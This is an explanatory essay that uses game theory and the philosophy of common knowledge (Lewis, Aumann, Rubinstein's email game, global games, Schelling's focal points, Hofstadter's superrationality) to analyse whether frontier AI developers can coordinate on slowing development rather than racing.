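# Tacit Common Knowledge and Coordination Among AI Developers

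## Tacit knowledge, common knowledge and the problem AI developers face

Tacit common knowledge is knowledge that the members of a group share, and know that they share, although nobody has announced it. The phrase has no fixed technical meaning. Philosophers, game theorists and psychologists study the ideas behind it because such knowledge lets people predict one another and coordinate their choices without a contract, and often without speaking. In the AI industry, a handful of companies decide how fast to develop their models and when to release them while guessing what their rivals will do. Shared expectations can lead these companies to show restraint, but can equally lead them to race one another or collude against their customers.

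In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that they expected the company to slow down or pause for a time if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Such a pause would be hard to verify. They pointed out that a training run is far easier to conceal than a missile silo, and that a developer that continued in secret while the others paused could take the lead. Anthropic could stop alone at once, but they thought this would mainly change which company was in front. Anthropic's choice therefore depends on what it believes about other developers' plans, which it cannot observe.

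As of December 2026, the main frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI compete with them, and Chinese developers are not far behind. Fortune (2026) reported that senior staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but not SpaceXAI, signed a July statement on preparing for a slowdown.

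Each developer decides how fast to develop its models, including when to start a large training run and whether to interrupt it. It also decides whether to release a finished model to the public, to a few chosen users or to nobody outside the company. OpenAI held back on both development and release in 2026. According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, it paused training on its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks and then gave the model to a limited set of users.

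### Knowing more than one can say

The scientist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) starts from the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and even while holding an entirely wrong theory of how she does it. A medical student can read the symptoms of a disease in a textbook, but this is useless until the student has learned to apply it with patients.

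Polanyi argued that a skilled person relies on many small clues while attending to something else, as a driver attends to the road or a doctor to the illness. Attending to the clues themselves spoils the performance. Teachers can help only so far, because pupils have to discover for themselves whatever the teacher cannot put into words.

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without stating it, and often could not fully state. AI research has plenty of it. Anthropic uses the phrase "research taste" for the judgement of which problems matter, which results to trust and when an approach is a dead end. Nobody has written that judgement down as a set of rules, and researchers mostly learn it by working in the field.

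### Everyone knows, and everyone knows that everyone knows

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, whether or not anyone knows that the others do. It is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) adapts a puzzle about a picnic from the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, which shows that behaviour can depend on this difference.

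Two diners, Cathy and Mark, have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each diner can see every face except their own, so everyone knows that somebody is messy. Nobody reaches for a napkin. Then the cook announces what they all already know, that at least one person has sauce on their face, and says he will keep ringing the dinner bell until everyone who is messy has wiped it off. Nobody moves at the first ring, but Cathy and Mark both wipe their faces at the second.

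Before the announcement, Cathy saw that Mark was messy but did not know whether her own face was. If it was clean, Mark would have seen no sauce anywhere and would not have known that anyone was messy, so she could not be sure that he knew. Once the cook has spoken in front of both of them, if Mark saw only clean faces, he would realise that he was the messy one and wipe his face at the first ring. He does nothing, so Cathy concludes that he can see sauce on her. Mark reasons about her in the same way.

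The cook's announcement is still needed when more diners are messy. With three messy diners, everyone knows that somebody is messy and everyone knows that everyone knows it, but without the announcement they would still sit there all evening. In general, *k* messy diners have *k* − 1 levels of knowledge before the announcement and need one more.

No one can think through an endless series of this kind. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, propose that people keep track of a few layers and treat an openly witnessed event as grounds for assuming the rest. The witnessing has to be open because, if the residents of an apartment block each watch vandalism through a crack in the curtains, they all know about it but none of them knows that the others do.

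### Lewis on convention, Aumann on common knowledge

The philosopher David Lewis needed common knowledge to explain what a convention is. In his book *Convention* (1969), a convention is a regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation. Everyone conforms to it and expects the others to conform. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible outcomes, and each wants everyone to conform so long as nearly everyone does. There must also be an alternative that they would have wanted everyone to follow if nearly everyone had followed it instead. All of this has to be common knowledge. Driving on the right fits the description, since driving on the left would have served just as well.

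Lewis also gave an account of how common knowledge arises, which allows for cases without any announcement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the group needs some state of affairs as a basis. Everyone has reason to believe that it holds and that the others have reason to believe it too. From this basis, everyone can infer some further fact. For that fact to become common knowledge, people must know that they share the same "rationality, inductive standards and background information."

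Similarity between rivals matters for that last condition. Suppose a worrying test result becomes public and one company's researchers think any sensible developer will now wait. They have common knowledge of this only if researchers elsewhere draw the same conclusion from the same result, and know that the others draw it too. They could easily be wrong. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate, because what people hold in common in this way may not be knowledge, or even true.

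The game theorist Robert Aumann supplied a definition that mathematicians could work with. For Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, two people have common knowledge of an event if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on. In notation, an event *E* is common knowledge when the world is in state ω if

*M*(ω) ⊆ *E*

The set *M*(ω) contains ω, the actual state of the world, and every state that at least one of the two people cannot tell apart from it. It also contains every state that at least one of them cannot tell apart from those, and so on until there are no new states to add. If *E* is true in every state in *M*(ω), *E* is common knowledge.

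In the picnic example, the set of states starts with "Cathy and Mark are both messy." Cathy cannot rule out "only Mark is messy," so that state is added. In that state, Mark could not rule out "nobody is messy," so this is added too, although both of them can see that it is false. "Somebody is messy" is false in this last state, so it is not common knowledge. The cook's announcement removes only that state.

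Aumann used the definition to prove that two people who start from the same prior probabilities must end up with the same probability for an event if their final probabilities are common knowledge between them. This strong result suggests how demanding a condition common knowledge is. Developers disagree about how dangerous their models are, so according to the theorem they must have started from different prior probabilities, lack common knowledge of one another's real estimates, or revise their beliefs in ways the theorem doesn't allow for.

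### Two ideas in one phrase

Tacit common knowledge combines two properties that can exist separately. An experienced doctor's ability to recognize a disease is tacit, and nobody else has to know that the doctor has it. The cook's statement is common knowledge at the picnic, but it is not tacit. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the knowledge is both tacit and common. A married couple lose each other in a department store. Both love cappuccino, and each knows that the other knows this, so they meet at the coffee bar without having arranged it.

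The couple could have put their knowledge into words, but Polanyi's doctor could have done so only partly, if at all. This difference matters for AI developers because a company can make an unspoken expectation ordinary common knowledge by publishing it, but it cannot publish its researchers' feel for when a model has become worrying. If rivals share that feel, it is probably because they have done similar work.

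### The pacing game

A small model shows what such knowledge can do for two companies. Companies A and B each choose whether to pace or race, without seeing the other's choice. Pacing means slowing the advance of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, while racing means developing at full speed regardless of the state of safety work. The payoffs are invented numbers that represent how good each outcome is for a company, given everything it cares about, including safety and profit. A's payoff comes first.

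| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Both companies like it best when both pace. A company that races alone gains the lead but also takes on more danger, so its payoff is 8. The company it leaves behind gets nothing.

The game has two equilibria in which each company makes a definite choice. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only its own choice. If both companies pace, one that switches to racing sees its payoff drop from 10 to 8. If both race, one that switches to pacing drops from 4 to 0. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or smaller prey alone.

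What should A do? Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will pace. Pacing then brings A 10*p* on average, and racing brings 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Pacing is at least as good when

10*p* ≥ 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to 6*p* ≥ 4, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A company that thinks its rival as likely to pace as to race should race, since it can expect 6 from racing and only 5 from pacing. Two companies that would both rather pace can thus end up racing, and neither has made a mistake.

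Two developers may still race even if each knows that the other would prefer to pace. Suppose A and B both have the payoffs in the table and each knows this about the other, but A thinks there is more than a one in three chance that B mistakes A for a company that would race regardless. If B believed this, it would race in self-defence. A's estimate of *p* therefore falls below 2/3, and A races. A does so because it doubts what B believes about A, and one more level of knowledge would only move the same doubt up a level.

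Even common knowledge of the whole table, and of the fact that both companies act rationally, leaves the outcome open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point with a different game: when people have common knowledge of payoffs and rationality alone, any choice that is best against some reasonable expectation remains possible. In the pacing game both choices pass that test. Companies need common knowledge of what each of them is going to do. If it is common knowledge that both will pace, *p* is 1 and neither has a reason to depart. Common knowledge that both will race locks them into racing just as firmly. (Game theorists have also worked out weaker substitutes for full common knowledge.)

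A habit of pacing would not quite be a convention in Lewis's sense. Drivers on the right want everyone else on the right, and if the custom were the left, they would want everyone on the left. But a company that is racing would much rather its rival paced, because it then gets 8 instead of 4. Later philosophers, among them Peter Vanderschraaf, loosened Lewis's definition. Vanderschraaf's version requires only that people follow an equilibrium that each would lose by leaving, that this is common knowledge, and that they would have followed a different equilibrium if they had expected different things of each other. Pacing could meet this definition.

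### When racing pays whatever the rival does

Suppose a company that races alone gets 12 instead of 8, perhaps because the lead gives it a lasting hold on the market. Racing then brings A 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*), against 10*p* for pacing. The difference is 4 − 2*p*, which is at least 2 however confident A is that B will pace. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and get 4 each, although each would get 10 if both paced.

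Common knowledge can solve the game with the payoff of 8, but it does not by itself solve the game with 12. Even if A were certain that B would pace, A would still do better by racing, getting 12 instead of 10. David Hume described a similar problem in 1740, with two farmers who need each other's help to harvest corn that ripens at different times. Because they understand each other, the farmer with the later crop foresees that her neighbour will have no reason to return her help after receiving it. She therefore doesn't offer any, and both lose corn.

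As the payoff from racing alone, *t*, rises from 8 to 12, the confidence A needs in order to pace rises gradually at first. A needs *p* to be at least 4/(14 − *t*), which is 2/3 when *t* is 8 and 4/5 when it is 9. At 10, A must be completely certain, and even then pacing only ties with racing. Above 10, no degree of confidence is enough.

Whether the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game depends on whether a company would still want to race if it were sure that its rivals were pacing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls it a prisoner's dilemma because a company or country slowing down alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat. But a company that paces alone does badly in both games, so this risk doesn't show which one the developers are in. Anthropic gives reasons on both sides. Its stated willingness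 to slow down if others do is what one would expect from a company in the coordination game, but its warning about the "enormous" incentive to defect points to the prisoner's dilemma.

The two statements are compatible if racing alone is so profitable because it is secret. If a company raced openly, its rivals would soon race too, and its lead would be worth less. Verification might then both raise each company's confidence that the others are pacing and reduce what it could gain by cheating. If that gain fell back below 10, pacing together would become an equilibrium again.

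## How much shared knowledge coordination needs in theory

Two companies in the pacing game will both pace if they have common knowledge that they will. Real companies have only partial information about each other, though some of it is good. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed that even almost complete shared knowledge can have a very different effect from common knowledge.

### The email game

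In *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989), two players play one of two coordination games, and only one of them learns which. In the AI version, a new kind of model is either dangerous or harmless. If it is dangerous, the payoffs are those of the pacing game. If it is harmless, the payoff from racing is 2 higher than the payoff from pacing, whatever the rival does. Company A tests the model and finds out which it is. The probability that the model is harmless is 0.51, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

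If A finds danger, its computer automatically emails B's computer. B's computer automatically confirms, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a 1 in 100 chance of going missing, and the exchange stops when one does. On average, 99 emails get through before one is lost. Each company can see how many emails its own computer has sent.

If B receives no email, either the model is harmless, or it is dangerous and A's first email was lost. The model is about 99% likely to be harmless, so B races.

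Now suppose A has found danger and emailed B, but has had no reply. A's email may have gone missing, which had a probability of 0.01. Or it may have arrived and B's reply gone missing, which had a probability of 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The chance that B never heard is therefore

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.5025

If B never heard, it races. Even if B would certainly pace after hearing, the probability A assigns to B pacing can be at most 0.4975. A needs that probability to be at least 2/3 before it will pace, so it races too.

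Next, suppose B has received one email and nothing after it. Either B's reply was lost, in which case A is still waiting for an answer and will race, or the reply arrived and A's next email was lost. The first case is again more likely, with probability 0.5025, so B races. The same argument then applies to A after one confirmation, to B after two emails, and so on. Both companies race after a hundred emails just as they would after one, although by then each knows of the danger, knows that the other knows, and so on through dozens of levels.

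Changing the payoffs would help, but making the network more reliable would not. Even if only one email in a million went missing, a company that got no reply would know that either its own email or the reply had been lost. Its own email was sent first and so is slightly more likely to be the lost one, which keeps the chance that it arrived just below one half. But if the payoff for racing alone were 5 instead of 8, A would need a confidence of only 4/9 to pace, and 0.4975 would be enough.

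### Why one email can work better than a hundred

Morris and Shin (1996) point out in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that the endless confirmations are a foolish way to communicate. The companies do better if B never replies. Suppose A plans to send a single email and pace whenever it finds danger, and B plans to pace whenever it gets the email. A is 99% sure that B will pace, so it expects a payoff of 9.9 from pacing and 7.96 from racing. When B gets the email, it is certain that A will pace. Both pace in 99 out of 100 dangerous cases, and in the other one A paces alone.

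Replies do harm because they give silence a meaning. When A expects no answer, it learns nothing from not getting one.

Another remedy is for a third party to notify both companies. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator to Rubinstein's game, so that neither player knows more than the other. If each company's notice has a 1% chance of going missing, a company that receives its own is 99% sure that its rival has one too, and both can pace. The paper concludes that how people communicate matters more than how many levels of knowledge they reach.

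Morris and Shin also trace the failure to two other features of the game. First, the companies cannot commit in advance. If A could commit before the test to pacing whenever it found danger, and B to pacing after one email, they would nearly always succeed, even with the endless replies. Second, the companies have different interests, since each would rather race alone than pace alone. If they pooled their results and split them equally, each would get 4 when only one paced, and pacing would never do worse than racing.

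Delayed messages can harm coordination as much as lost ones. Morris and Shin describe a message that arrives either at once or a moment later, with equal probability, and neither company can tell which. A does not want to pace alone, so it waits until it is sure B has started, and B waits for A in the same way. No pair of starting times satisfies both, so neither ever starts. A calendar date would solve this particular problem, because neither company would have to guess when the other started counting.

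### Common p-belief

*Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) introduced common *p*-belief, which explains why one email can be enough for coordination in some cases when a hundred are not enough in others. People are confident of something, in the sense used here, if they give it a probability of *p* or more. A fact is common *p*-belief when everyone is confident of it, everyone is confident that everyone is confident of it, and so on.

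This series is also endless, but we can avoid checking every step by finding one event that meets two conditions. Whenever the event happens, everyone must believe with probability at least *p* that it has happened, and everyone must believe the fact with at least that probability too. The fact is then common *p*-belief whenever the event happens. With a single email, the event is the email's arrival. When it arrives, B is certain that it has and A is 99% sure, so the danger is common 0.99-belief. With endless confirmations, no event meets both conditions for any *p* of 1/2 or more, because at every stage one company thinks its last email is more likely to have gone missing than to have arrived.

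*Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (Oyama, 2015) states the resulting theorem for equilibria in which each player's choice is best whenever the others are at least *p* likely to make theirs. Such an equilibrium remains available if the payoffs are common *p*-belief and players know their own. For the equilibrium in which both companies pace, *p* is 2/3. Suppose each company paces exactly when it is at least 2/3 sure that the danger is common 2/3-belief. Any company that paces is then at least 2/3 sure that its rival is pacing too, which is enough to make pacing its best choice. Both racing is still an equilibrium, so common *p*-belief makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it.

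Common 2/3-belief is much weaker than common knowledge, but a company can be confident at every level separately and still lack it. A might be 90% sure that B takes the danger seriously and 90% sure that B trusts A to do the same, yet only 80% sure of both at once. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) constructs extreme cases in which each of two players is 99% sure of a fact, 99% sure that the other is 99% sure of it, and so on without end, yet the fact is not even common 0.51-belief.

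Common belief is much easier to reach when the required confidence is below 1/2. Morris and Shin report that if two players start from the same prior probabilities, a fact that was likely enough initially will probably be common *p*-belief for any given *p* under 1/2, however they communicate. In the version where the payoff for racing alone is 5, a company needs a confidence of 4/9. If the danger was 99% likely from the start, it is common 4/9-belief at least 95% of the time. There is no such guarantee when the required confidence is 2/3.

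### Small private doubts

Companies do not usually deal with each other through automatic email, but private estimates can produce the same result as the email game, as Carlsson and van Damme (1993) found in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. In a global game, the payoffs are random and each player observes them with its own small error.

Suppose the danger reduces the payoff from racing by *d*. A company that races alone gets 8 − *d*, and if both race, each gets 4 − *d*. Pacing still gives 10 if the rival also paces and 0 if it races. A company should pace if it thinks the probability that its rival will pace is at least (4 − *d*)/6.

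| *d* | Payoff from racing alone | Payoff if both race | Confidence needed to pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, racing is best if *d* is below −2 and pacing is best if it is above 4. Between those values, the companies could settle on either racing or pacing if *d* were common knowledge.

Now suppose each company estimates *d* from its own tests, with a slight error and without seeing the other's result. A company whose estimate is barely above −2 thinks its rival's estimate is about as likely to be lower as higher. A rival with an estimate below −2 will race, so the odds that the rival will pace are roughly even at best. The company would pace only if it were nearly certain that its rival would too, so it races. A company with a slightly higher estimate can work this out, and races for the same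 reason. The same reasoning extends racing to higher estimates until even odds are enough to justify pacing, which happens at *d* = 1. Companies with estimates above 4 pace whatever their rivals do, and similar reasoning extends pacing down to 1.

So each company paces if its estimate is above 1 and races if its estimate is below 1, however small the errors are. In the original pacing game *d* = 0, so both companies race, even though each is almost certain of the payoffs and would much rather that both paced.

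Van Damme and Carlsson proved the general result for games with two players and two choices. As the errors shrink to zero, the players have to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that is the choice that does better against a rival who is equally likely to race or pace. Against such a rival, racing brings 6 on average and pacing brings 5. Racing is "safer" only in the sense that a company loses less by being wrong about its rival, and it may well be more dangerous for everybody else.

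Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, apply this reasoning to bank runs and currency crises, where people can end up worse off because each fears what the others will do. They also use it to explain why public information can have an effect out of proportion to its content. Financial markets react when a central banker states the obvious, because everyone learns what everyone else has just heard. A published test result could likewise have a greater effect than the same result sent privately to every company.

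A company's promise to pace may be insincere. A company that plans to race gets 8 if its rival paces and only 4 if it doesn't, so it has an incentive to persuade its rival to pace. In Morris and Shin's analysis, not all players with this incentive can be relied on to tell the truth, although talk may still help a little.

A visible first move is more convincing. Torges's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes a toy model of two AI developers. If they choose at the same time, the outcome is open, but if one sees the other's choice first, it follows that choice. The pacing game works the same way. Once A has visibly slowed down and cannot quickly reverse, B gets 10 by pacing and 8 by racing. But Torges expects a close race to be more like simultaneous choice, because each developer commits before it can see what the other has done.

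### Focal points and corporate culture

A company still needs some basis for its first guess about what its rival will do. The economist Thomas Schelling offered an answer in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they could not communicate. Most picked Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. They lived in New Haven, Connecticut, whose trains run to Grand Central.

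Grand Central is a focal point, an option that people pick because each expects the others to find it obvious, even though it is no better a place to meet than many others. Schelling thought that finding a focal point depended more on imagination than on logic, and also on who the people were and what they knew about each other. Two people from New Haven don't need to exchange messages, because they have the same reason for choosing Grand Central and each can expect the other to see it. In Monderer and Samet's terms, a focal point can give each player enough confidence in the other even if they exchange no emails.

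Schelling argued that opponents can use focal points too, as long as both prefer some agreement to none. The armies of the Second World War largely avoided using poison gas on each other, and Schelling considered this mostly a tacit agreement. Both sides could recognise "no gas" as a limit, while allowing some gas would have raised the questions of how much, where and against whom.

A result by Morris and Shin gives a reason to expect such blunt limits. Suppose two companies choose a speed of development from a continuous range and each tries to match the other, though both would be better off going slowly in danger and fast otherwise. The chance of danger is 50%. A knows whether it is present, while B's evidence is right 99% of the time. In danger, A's best speed is a weighted average of B's two speeds, with 0.99 on the slow one and 0.01 on the fast one. When there is no danger, the weights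 swap. The gap between A's two speeds is therefore 98% of the gap between B's. By the same reasoning, B's gap is 98% of A's, so both gaps must be zero. The companies choose the same speed whether or not there is danger, even though the true state is common 0.99-belief. If they could choose only between pausing and carrying on, they could still respond to the danger despite a little doubt.

There may also be several obvious limits, and rivals may prefer different ones. A company in the lead would like everyone to stop now, while a company behind would like to catch up first. Torges compares this problem to two friends who want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky.

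David Kreps, an economist at Stanford, applied focal points to companies in "Corporate Culture and Economic Theory" (1990). A contract cannot cover events that nobody has foreseen, so employees and suppliers have to trust the company to treat them decently when one occurs. The company cannot promise a particular action, but it can be known for applying a simple principle to whatever comes up. Kreps sees corporate culture as largely this principle and the ways the company passes it on. People can use the principle to predict what the company will do, and check afterwards whether it followed the principle. Since the company's reputation depends on following the principle, it has a reason to do so even when an exception would be more profitable.

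Kreps was writing about people who deal with a company repeatedly, and rivals are a harder case. If two AI companies both follow the rule that no model is released before its safety tests are finished, each can predict the other in situations they have never discussed. But reputation can enforce the rule only if outsiders can tell when a company has broken it. A shared culture also need not favour pacing. "Never let a competitor get ahead" is an equally simple rule, and companies that know they share it can predict one another very well.

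### Five companies

Shared background may matter even more when there are more companies. Suppose there are five, and each gets 10 if they all pace. A company that paces while any rival races gets 0. A company that races gets 8 if the other four pace and 4 otherwise.

A company now needs to be at least 2/3 sure that all four rivals will pace. If their choices are independent and each paces with probability *q*, then

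*q*⁴ ≥ 2/3, or *q* ≥ 0.904

Even 0.9 is not quite enough. If each rival is 80% likely to pace, the chance that all four will is only 41%.

But companies with a common background probably don't choose independently. If the four rivals read the same evidence in the same way and always make the same choice, pacing is worthwhile as long as each is at least 2/3 likely to pace. If each is 70% likely to pace, all four pace 70% of the time when they move together, but only 24% of the time when they choose independently. Similarity can therefore make pacing worthwhile without making any one company more inclined to pace, but it also makes it more likely that all of them race.

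Private doubts make coordination harder for five companies than for two. In the global game, a company at the point of switching from racing to pacing has no idea where its estimate of the danger ranks among the five, so there is only a 1 in 5 chance that all four rivals have higher estimates and will pace. The danger *d* therefore has to reach 2.8 before the companies will pace, compared with 1 for two companies.

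Talking in small groups does not necessarily solve this. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2002) extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. Five chief executives could meet many times in twos and threes and still be unable to coordinate, even though a single meeting of all five might have been enough.

### Does anyone reason this far?

A company that has sent fifty emails must follow about a hundred steps of argument to conclude that it should race. Hardly anybody thinks like this. According to *Common Knowledge on Networks* (Liddell and DeDeo, 2015), people in real life rarely reason deeply about other people's reasoning, even when passenger jets might collide.

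Liddell and DeDeo model simpler rules. An "egoist" assumes that everyone else knows what he knows and joins in as soon as he sees enough willing people, so he may end up acting alone. A more careful person assumes that the others are egoists and joins only if enough of them are sure to join. In their model, this one extra step of reasoning leads to the same choices as common knowledge would.

Shallow reasoning could let the companies in the email game coordinate on pacing. The argument for racing starts with a company that has heard nothing and moves up one email at a time. A company that stops reasoning after three steps never reaches the case of fifty emails, so the argument gives it no reason to race in that case. If its rival expects this, the rival should pace too. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) offers some experimental support, since its 802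 participants tried to coordinate on very little shared knowledge. But they did so despite large penalties for failing, which is the curse in the title. A company can also hire people to reason through more steps, and its rival may worry that it has.

The conclusion from global games is harder to avoid, because a company can reach it with almost no reasoning. Morris and Shin show that a player in such a game chooses correctly if it estimates the payoffs, assumes that every possible share of the other players joining in is equally likely, and does whatever is best on that assumption. With one rival, this means assuming that the rival is equally likely to pace or race. In the original pacing game, a company that has no idea what its rival will do therefore races. To pace, it needs a particular reason to think that this rival is at least twice as likely to pace as to race.

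## Predicting a similar rival by consulting one's own reasoning

A company could have confidence in a rival because the rival thinks much as it does. Even if the company knows little about the rival's plans, it can ask what it would do in the rival's place and, if the two are alike enough, use the answer to predict what the rival will do. Some thinkers go further and argue that similar players have grounds to cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma, where expecting the other player to cooperate is not in itself a reason to do the same.

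### Hofstadter's twenty friends

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made this argument in *Scientific American* in 1983, in columns he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). He wrote to twenty friends and asked each to reply, without consulting anyone, with C for cooperate or D for defect. Each reply would count as a move against each of the other nineteen friends. For each pair, the magazine would pay $3 each to two cooperators, $1 each to two defectors, or $5 to a defector and nothing to a cooperator. If all twenty cooperated, each would get $57, and if all defected, $19.

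Hofstadter reasoned that the friends all faced the same problem and had only their reasoning to go on. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Likewise, if reason favours one letter, every good reasoner will send it. The only possible results are then all C and all D, and all C pays three times as much.

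He called people who think like this superrational. They have to count on the others being rational, on the others counting on everyone else to be rational, and so on. Superrationality therefore needs something close to common knowledge of a way of reasoning, rather than of an event or a test result.

Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. One of the six decided by flipping a coin, and another cooperated because he did not want an international journal to record him as a defector. Robert Axelrod, known for his research on how well cooperation does when the game is repeated, had no qualms about defecting.

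Scott Buresh gave the most useful answer here. He assumed that the others were reasoning as he was. Since he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he expected six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. He then worked out that defecting would pay him far more than joining them, so he defected. He predicted his peers well by consulting his own reasoning, but this gave him no reason to cooperate. Hofstadter complained that Buresh had treated his own decision as independent of the decisions he was predicting.

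Hofstadter also offered his readers a lottery with a prize of $1 million divided by the total number of entries. Readers could enter as many times as they liked by writing the number of entries they wanted on a postcard. He guessed that about 10,000 people had considered the offer carefully. Superrational readers would each have rolled an imaginary die with 6,667 faces and sent one entry only if a particular face came up, which would have made the expected prize nearly $520,000. More than 2,000 people wrote in. Over half of them asked for a single entry, but fourteen asked for a googolplex, a number far too long to write out, which reduced the prize to effectively nothing. Hofstadter suspected that nearly everyone who sent a huge number thought nobody else would.

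### The prisoner's dilemma as a Newcomb problem

David Lewis thought that defecting in the prisoner's dilemma was rational, but he also showed why it is tempting to think that cooperating is. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), he connected the game to Newcomb's problem, in which a player keeps whatever is in a closed box and may also take $1,000 from an open one. The closed box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor has foreseen that the player will leave the $1,000, and nothing otherwise.

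Lewis pointed out that the prediction does not have to come before the player's choice, as long as the player cannot affect it. One way to make the prediction would be to put a replica of the player in the same situation and see what the replica does. The easiest replica to find is another person, such as a fellow prisoner. Suppose each of two prisoners can take $1,000, and each gets $1 million if the other does not take the $1,000. Both do better if neither takes the $1,000 than if both do, but each gains $1,000 by taking it, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and each prisoner also faces a Newcomb problem.

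The other prisoner can be a very poor replica. With these sums, a player who leaves the $1,000 can expect more money than one who takes it if the two prisoners are more than 50.05% likely to decide alike. The threshold is so low because $1,000 is tiny compared with $1 million.

### How alike two companies would have to be

The bar is higher in the prisoner's dilemma version of the pacing game, where racing alone pays 12. Let *q* be the probability that B's choice matches A's, whichever choice A makes. If A paces, it gets 10 when B matches it and 0 when B does not. If A races, it gets 4 when B matches it and 12 when B does not. Pacing has at least as high an expected payoff when

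10*q* ≥ 4*q* + 12(1 − *q*)

which simplifies to 18*q* ≥ 12, or *q* ≥ 2/3. If A thinks a match is 90% likely, it can expect 9 if it paces and 4.8 if it races. With even odds it can expect 5 and 8.

Decision theorists disagree about whether A should act on these figures. Evidential decision theorists say it should, because they judge an action by the outcome they would expect given that it is taken, and A's pacing is evidence that a company very like A is pacing too. Causal decision theorists count only what an action causes. They say A should race, because its choice doesn't affect B's and racing is better for A whatever B does. Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, described the two views in similar terms and sided with the causal one. He would defect even if he were certain that the other player would make the same choice as him.

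Two causal theorists who are exact copies of each other will get 4 points each, and two evidential theorists will get 10 each. Causal theorists can accept this and still say that each evidential theorist gave up 2 points by not racing against a company that was going to pace anyway.

In the coordination game, *p* is A's confidence that B will pace, and it stays the same whatever A chooses. The matching probability *q* describes how A's estimate of B's choice changes with A's own choice. The two are easy to confuse, especially as both have to reach 2/3. Suppose A is 95% sure that B will pace, and would be just as sure if A itself raced. In the coordination game A should pace. In the prisoner's dilemma A can expect 11.6 from racing and 9.5 from pacing, so even an evidential theorist would race. The evidential argument works only if B's choice varies with A's, so A's trust in B is not enough.

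Past behaviour may reveal very little about whether B would pace if A did. If A and B have both raced for years, their choices have always matched, but this shows only what B does when A races. Suppose A is sure that B will keep racing if A does, which gives A a payoff of 4. If A paces, it gets 10 if B also paces and 0 if B races, so pacing has the higher expected payoff if B is more than 40% likely to pace when A does. A has never paced, so it has no record from which to estimate that probability.

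The dispute matters less if the companies face the same choice repeatedly. Schmidt-Petri (2004), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners Dilemmas*, argues that a player should take both boxes when the problem occurs once, but only the closed box when it repeats indefinitely. AI developers release one model after another, so A's restraint this year might cause B to hold back next year, provided B can see it. A causal theorist can accept this as a reason for pacing.

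### Companies are poor copies of one another

Researchers at rival developers use many of the same terms and may agree that a certain test result is alarming, but their companies can still respond to it differently. If both companies describe a model as dangerous, one may see the danger as a reason to wait and the other as a reason to finish before its rival.

Many people also shape a company's decision. Suppose the researchers at A and B would make the same recommendation 90% of the time, and are as likely to recommend pacing as racing. Each company's board overrules its researchers 20% of the time, for reasons unconnected with the other company. The final decisions then match only about 64% of the time, just short of 2/3.

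A's board is in a worse position than that figure suggests, because it hears its researchers' recommendation before it votes. If A's researchers recommend pacing, B's probably do too, and B is 74% likely to pace. The board's own vote does not change that estimate, because the companies have similar researchers but not similar boards. The board can therefore expect 9.92 from racing and 7.4 from pacing. It has a fairly good forecast because the researchers are similar, and in a prisoner's dilemma it will use that forecast as Buresh did.

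Close similarity could also make both companies race. If A's managers notice that they are inclined to race, they will predict the same of B. Even in the original pacing game, where both would rather pace, this prediction could lead them to race. Hofstadter saw this danger in a puzzle he got from the mathematician Bob Wolf. Twenty people sit alone, each with a button. Anyone who pushes the button gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing.

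Hofstadter thought it obvious that nobody should push, but Wolf said he would push without hesitating. A person who feels slight doubt may realise that the other nineteen probably feel it too. That makes it much more likely that somebody will push, which is a reason for more doubt. Hofstadter called this "reverberant doubt" and thought that clever people would give in to it fastest. The worry is justified, because if the others decide independently, holding back is worthwhile only if each of them is at least about 89% likely to hold back.

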